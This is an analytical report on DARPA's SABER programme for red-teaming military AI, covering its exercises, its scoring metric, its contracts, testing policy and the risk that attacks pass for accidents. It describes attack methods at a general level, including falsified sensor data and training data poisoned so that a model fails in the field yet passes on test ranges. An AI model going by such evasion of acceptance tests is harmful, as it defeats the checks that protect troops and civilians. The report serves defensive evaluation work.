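DARPA had already funded several years of research on the models themselves. Its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme, which began work around 2020, mainly produced tools for researchers. One was Armory, a test bed that runs the same attacks against different defences under the same conditions. GARD teams also extended the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began at IBM, and released APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Google researchers contributed teaching material on evaluating defences. These tools make it harder to publish a defence that only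 works against weak attacks, but they mostly test a model on a computer, without the vehicle or crew that depends on it.

DARPA's next programme responds to a lack of evidence about real systems. According to its web page, *SABER*, nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. RAND's patched Jeep was outdoors, but the detectors were not part of a working military system.

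The Pentagon has long had red teams, groups that play the enemy to find weaknesses, for ordinary cybersecurity. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to prospective bidders, lists what the Pentagon lacks for red-teaming AI: suitable tools, a testing ground, established procedures, and guidelines for certifying team members. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI has been "overly focused on the model" when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, sensors, data links or training data.

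### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER's red team combines physical changes to the surroundings, adversarial AI, cyber operations and electronic warfare. These methods can support one another. For example, someone who breaks into a computer and copies a model's weights can then use a white-box attack instead of a black-box one. RAND's 2022 study left out such intrusions.

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, because researchers usually had the model's weights and full control of its input. This assumption is reasonable for a single method, such as a printed patch, but less safe for a combination of methods, which may do harm that tests of each method alone have not measured.

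SABER counts only attacks that work through the AI. The red team may break into a vehicle's computer and falsify the sensor data so that the model steers the vehicle wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the results relevant to AI, but an enemy would have no reason to follow it, so SABER will measure only part of the risk to each machine.

In the first exercise, a driverless ground vehicle must cross difficult terrain to reach a goal, and the red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed. DARPA expects the vehicle to have ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. The second exercise uses a rotary-wing drone, probably with only the two kinds of camera, that can carry out a reconnaissance or strike mission without direct human control. The red team tries to make more of the drone's missions fail. Bastian's slides suggest that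 methods covering two such different machines should also apply to new ones, although two is a small sample.

Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. A government team carries out the attacks, first with existing tools to establish a baseline and then with new ones supplied by contractors. The owners of the vehicle and drone will get feedback, but improving their defences is outside the programme, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

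The call for proposals does not guarantee attackers any passwords, hidden access or model weights in advance. According to the FAQ, DARPA will try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which presumably means the attacker cannot even submit inputs to the model. Comparing these levels would help show how well secrecy protects a real system, a question that RAND's test on tiny photographs left open.

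The exercises also cover the process that retrains the models. DARPA gives the example of poisoned training data that makes a model fail in one environment but perform well on test ranges. An acceptance test on such a range would miss the fault, as it would miss the radio backdoors described earlier. A human supervises the machine during the tests, and the red team's score accounts for any effect on that person's decisions.

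SABER's stated hypothesis is that a red team with these combined methods can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. The design is a weak test of this, because DARPA compares the later experiments with the first one. By month nine, the red team will have studied the same machine for eight months and would probably do better even with its old tools. A second team that kept the old tools would help separate the effect of the new methods from that of practice.

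### One score for damage, time and cost

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness, R, as

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without an attack. If a drone normally completes 80% of its missions but only 24% under attack, P is 0.3. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ_P, θ_T and θ_C set how much each quantity matters, and add to 1. A high R means the attack is damaging, quick or cheap.

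Suppose that the weights are equal, T is 0.5 and C is 0.4. If the attack cuts performance to 60% of normal, the average of the three quantities is 0.5 and R is 2.0. If it cuts performance to 30%, the average is 0.4 and R is 2.5. Here are the scores for these two attacks and two others:

| Attack | P | T | C | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| More damaging | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
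| As damaging as the baseline, but quicker and cheaper | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| Harmless, instant and free | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.0 |

DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. The more damaging attack would meet the target for month six but not for month nine. The quicker and cheaper attack would meet the month-nine target while doing no more damage than the baseline.

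In the last row, the harmless attack gets the best score, which is absurd. Putting 80% of the weight on P and 10% on each of the others fixes this, because the harmless attack then scores 1.25 and the more damaging one 3.0. DARPA may choose different weights for the two exercises, and will decide how to scale time and cost only after each baseline experiment. A higher R for the drone than for the vehicle would therefore not show that the drone is easier to attack.

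P also does not distinguish between very different failures. A drone that turns back and a drone that strikes friendly troops both count as failed missions. A ground vehicle that drives at full speed to the wrong place shows no loss of speed. These differences matter more than the average for fire control, and a commander would need to know how often each kind of failure occurred.

Chance could easily hide the improvements DARPA is looking for. Suppose the drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 8 of 20 under attack. P is then 0.5, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.89. With equal weights and the same T and C as in the baseline, R is 2.1 but could lie between 1.7 and 2.5. A 20% improvement would be within that range, and a week may not allow many more missions.

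Bastian's slides call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging. The call for proposals gives the metric a better purpose, showing a range of trade-offs instead of a single best attack. To see those trade-offs, users would need separate values for P, T and C, along with the number of runs.

### Contracts and schedule

DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts began in February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in a database of federal contracts, lists an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4,699,075 that runs until the end of January 2028, and records 51 bids. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems. The company's job is to develop ways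 to attack and assess AI systems, although the headline describes defending them from data poisoning.

In May, Kitware (2026), a software company in New York State, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks, and Scientific Systems Company helps with autonomous machines. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

If the programme's 24 months began in February, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish the most useful ones, since much of the work is classified and contractors need its approval to publish anything.

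In mid-October 2026, four driverless vehicles from RACER, another DARPA programme, searched a range at Fort Knox for simulated enemies. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that they moved and detected targets by themselves but that a human had to approve every engagement. It adds that the testers consider the vehicles ready to deploy. A bidder's question in SABER's FAQ assumed that the red team would attack RACER vehicles, and DARPA's reply did not correct this. If the bidder was right, the Army could field such vehicles before the red team finishes testing them.

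### Official duties to test

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012, requires testing of autonomous weapons, but no weapon has to pass SABER. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), aims to make failures less likely and less harmful. It calls for realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, says in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, can be stopped and are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". The directive sets no numerical threshold for this robustness, so testers have to choose the attacks and decide how many failures to accept.

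On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit learned systems, because a program that proposes targets and a drone that strikes them may each pass their own tests but fail when used together. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update that tightens the existing definitions.

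The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff from about 94 to 46 and to stop using contractors. DARPA names the office as one of the intended users of SABER's methods, so it would have to take on unfamiliar and demanding tests with about half the staff.

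Congress may also move some of the testing to a new command. A Senate bill would create one for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own authority for operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know the machines well and could work quickly, but they would answer to a commander whose job is to get those machines into service.

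The GAO report of October 2026 suggests that many project teams need outside help. NPR reports that six of the ten officials surveyed had identified risks in using their AI projects in an operational environment, which may be a good sign because it means someone had checked. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, which is more worrying. A model that passes its tests can lose accuracy when the enemy repaints its trucks, and without monitoring nobody would notice until something went wrong. The Pentagon division that teaches staff about its responsible-AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

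Britain's nearest equivalent to the directive is JSP 936, which its Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers all military AI, not just weapons, so software that only proposes targets falls under the same rules as a missile that recognises them. The ministry expects project teams to show that their systems are reliable, robust and secure.

### Fielding quickly or testing more

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier, he had signed a memo on systems that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memo's main rules. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must issue interim or time-limited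 approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and must accept test results from other parts of the government. They may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

There is a case for shorter testing. Suppose that a new system would stop 40 drone attacks a month. Testing it for another three months would let through 120 attacks. If the extra tests led engineers to fix a fault that would have let through ten attacks a month, the fix would take a year to prevent as many attacks as the delay let through, and by then the enemy may have changed its drones. Combat also exposes faults that no test range would, as both armies in Ukraine have found.

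In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) worries mainly about harm to the wrong people, and asks how the Pentagon would reduce the risks to American and allied forces if it compresses testing or limits human judgement over the use of force. Counting only missed attacks would not measure those risks, as the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 show.

Learning from combat also works much better for ordinary faults than for weaknesses that an enemy has found. Ordinary faults cause trouble from time to time, and engineers can correct them as reports come in. An enemy who finds a way to blind the system can save it for a large raid, and if every unit runs the same model, they may all fail that night. If the system would otherwise have stopped 200 drones in that raid, the loss would exceed the 120 attacks that fielding it early had prevented. The argument therefore depends on how likely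 such a shared weakness is and whether a red team would find it first, and nobody has good figures for either.

The rule on repeated reviews also needs care with learned models, because retraining can change how a system behaves on some inputs without changing its hardware or purpose. If officials do not count retraining as a material change, they could reuse results from the earlier model. The US Air Force program that failed with a new sensor and viewing angle shows that even an unchanged model can need another test.

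Commanders could use a new system under an interim approval while a red team looks for weaknesses. The approval would cover only situations where a false alarm would do little harm, such as over open ground with no friendly aircraft nearby, and would expire unless someone renewed it. A nine-month exercise is too slow for software that changes every few weeks, but each SABER experiment takes only about a week, so a permanent team with its tools ready could test every major update.

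### When an attack looks like an accident

When a system fails in a crisis, engineers may not be able to tell in time whether an enemy caused the failure. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), commissioned by the British Foreign Office and published on 29 September, examines how attacks that cause such failures could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes that it can gain a decisive advantage through force.

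Suppose a country's air-defence software has 20 unexplained failures in a normal year, and an attack causes one of them. Any given failure then has a 5% chance of being caused by an attack. If attacks become 20 times as common during a crisis while other faults stay at the same level, the chance rises to 51%. A real commander would know neither rate, and could easily dismiss an attack as a fault or retaliate for an ordinary fault.

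RAND concludes from five scenarios that this ambiguity creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust. It also finds that attacks on AI may favour the side that strikes first, and that a country's defences lose credibility if others merely believe its AI is vulnerable. Some conventional forces share command and communication systems with nuclear forces, so an attack meant for the conventional forces could accidentally hit the nuclear ones. RAND recommends fallback systems, investigations after serious incidents, more information sharing among allies, and agreed channels for talking to opponents. If SABER kept records of how each machine behaved under known attacks, investigators could compare unexplained failures with them.

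In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) is less alarmed about AI itself. The report argues that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, and that escalation will still depend on what was hit and how many people died. But it agrees with RAND that foreign interference is hard to tell from ordinary failure in complex AI systems. It also argues that people are the most vulnerable part of the system, since an enemy can deceive them directly and they lose skills as they hand tasks to machines.

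At a workshop for the report, policy experts and scholars discussed how NATO might respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered detonating a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse highly escalatory and politically unacceptable over NATO territory. These were the views of one group in Washington, and Russian commanders might see the same steps differently.

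The two reports disagree most clearly about secrecy. Kunertova recommends that NATO make its sensitive AI systems a "black box" to adversaries, so that they cannot be sure how to attack them, although NATO must still hold people accountable for what the systems do. This secrecy could make it harder to persuade an opponent, through the channels that RAND recommends, that a missile hit the wrong target by mistake. NATO could reduce this problem by keeping its models secret but agreeing in advance what evidence it would share after an accident, such as the missile's flight path and the times of its commands.
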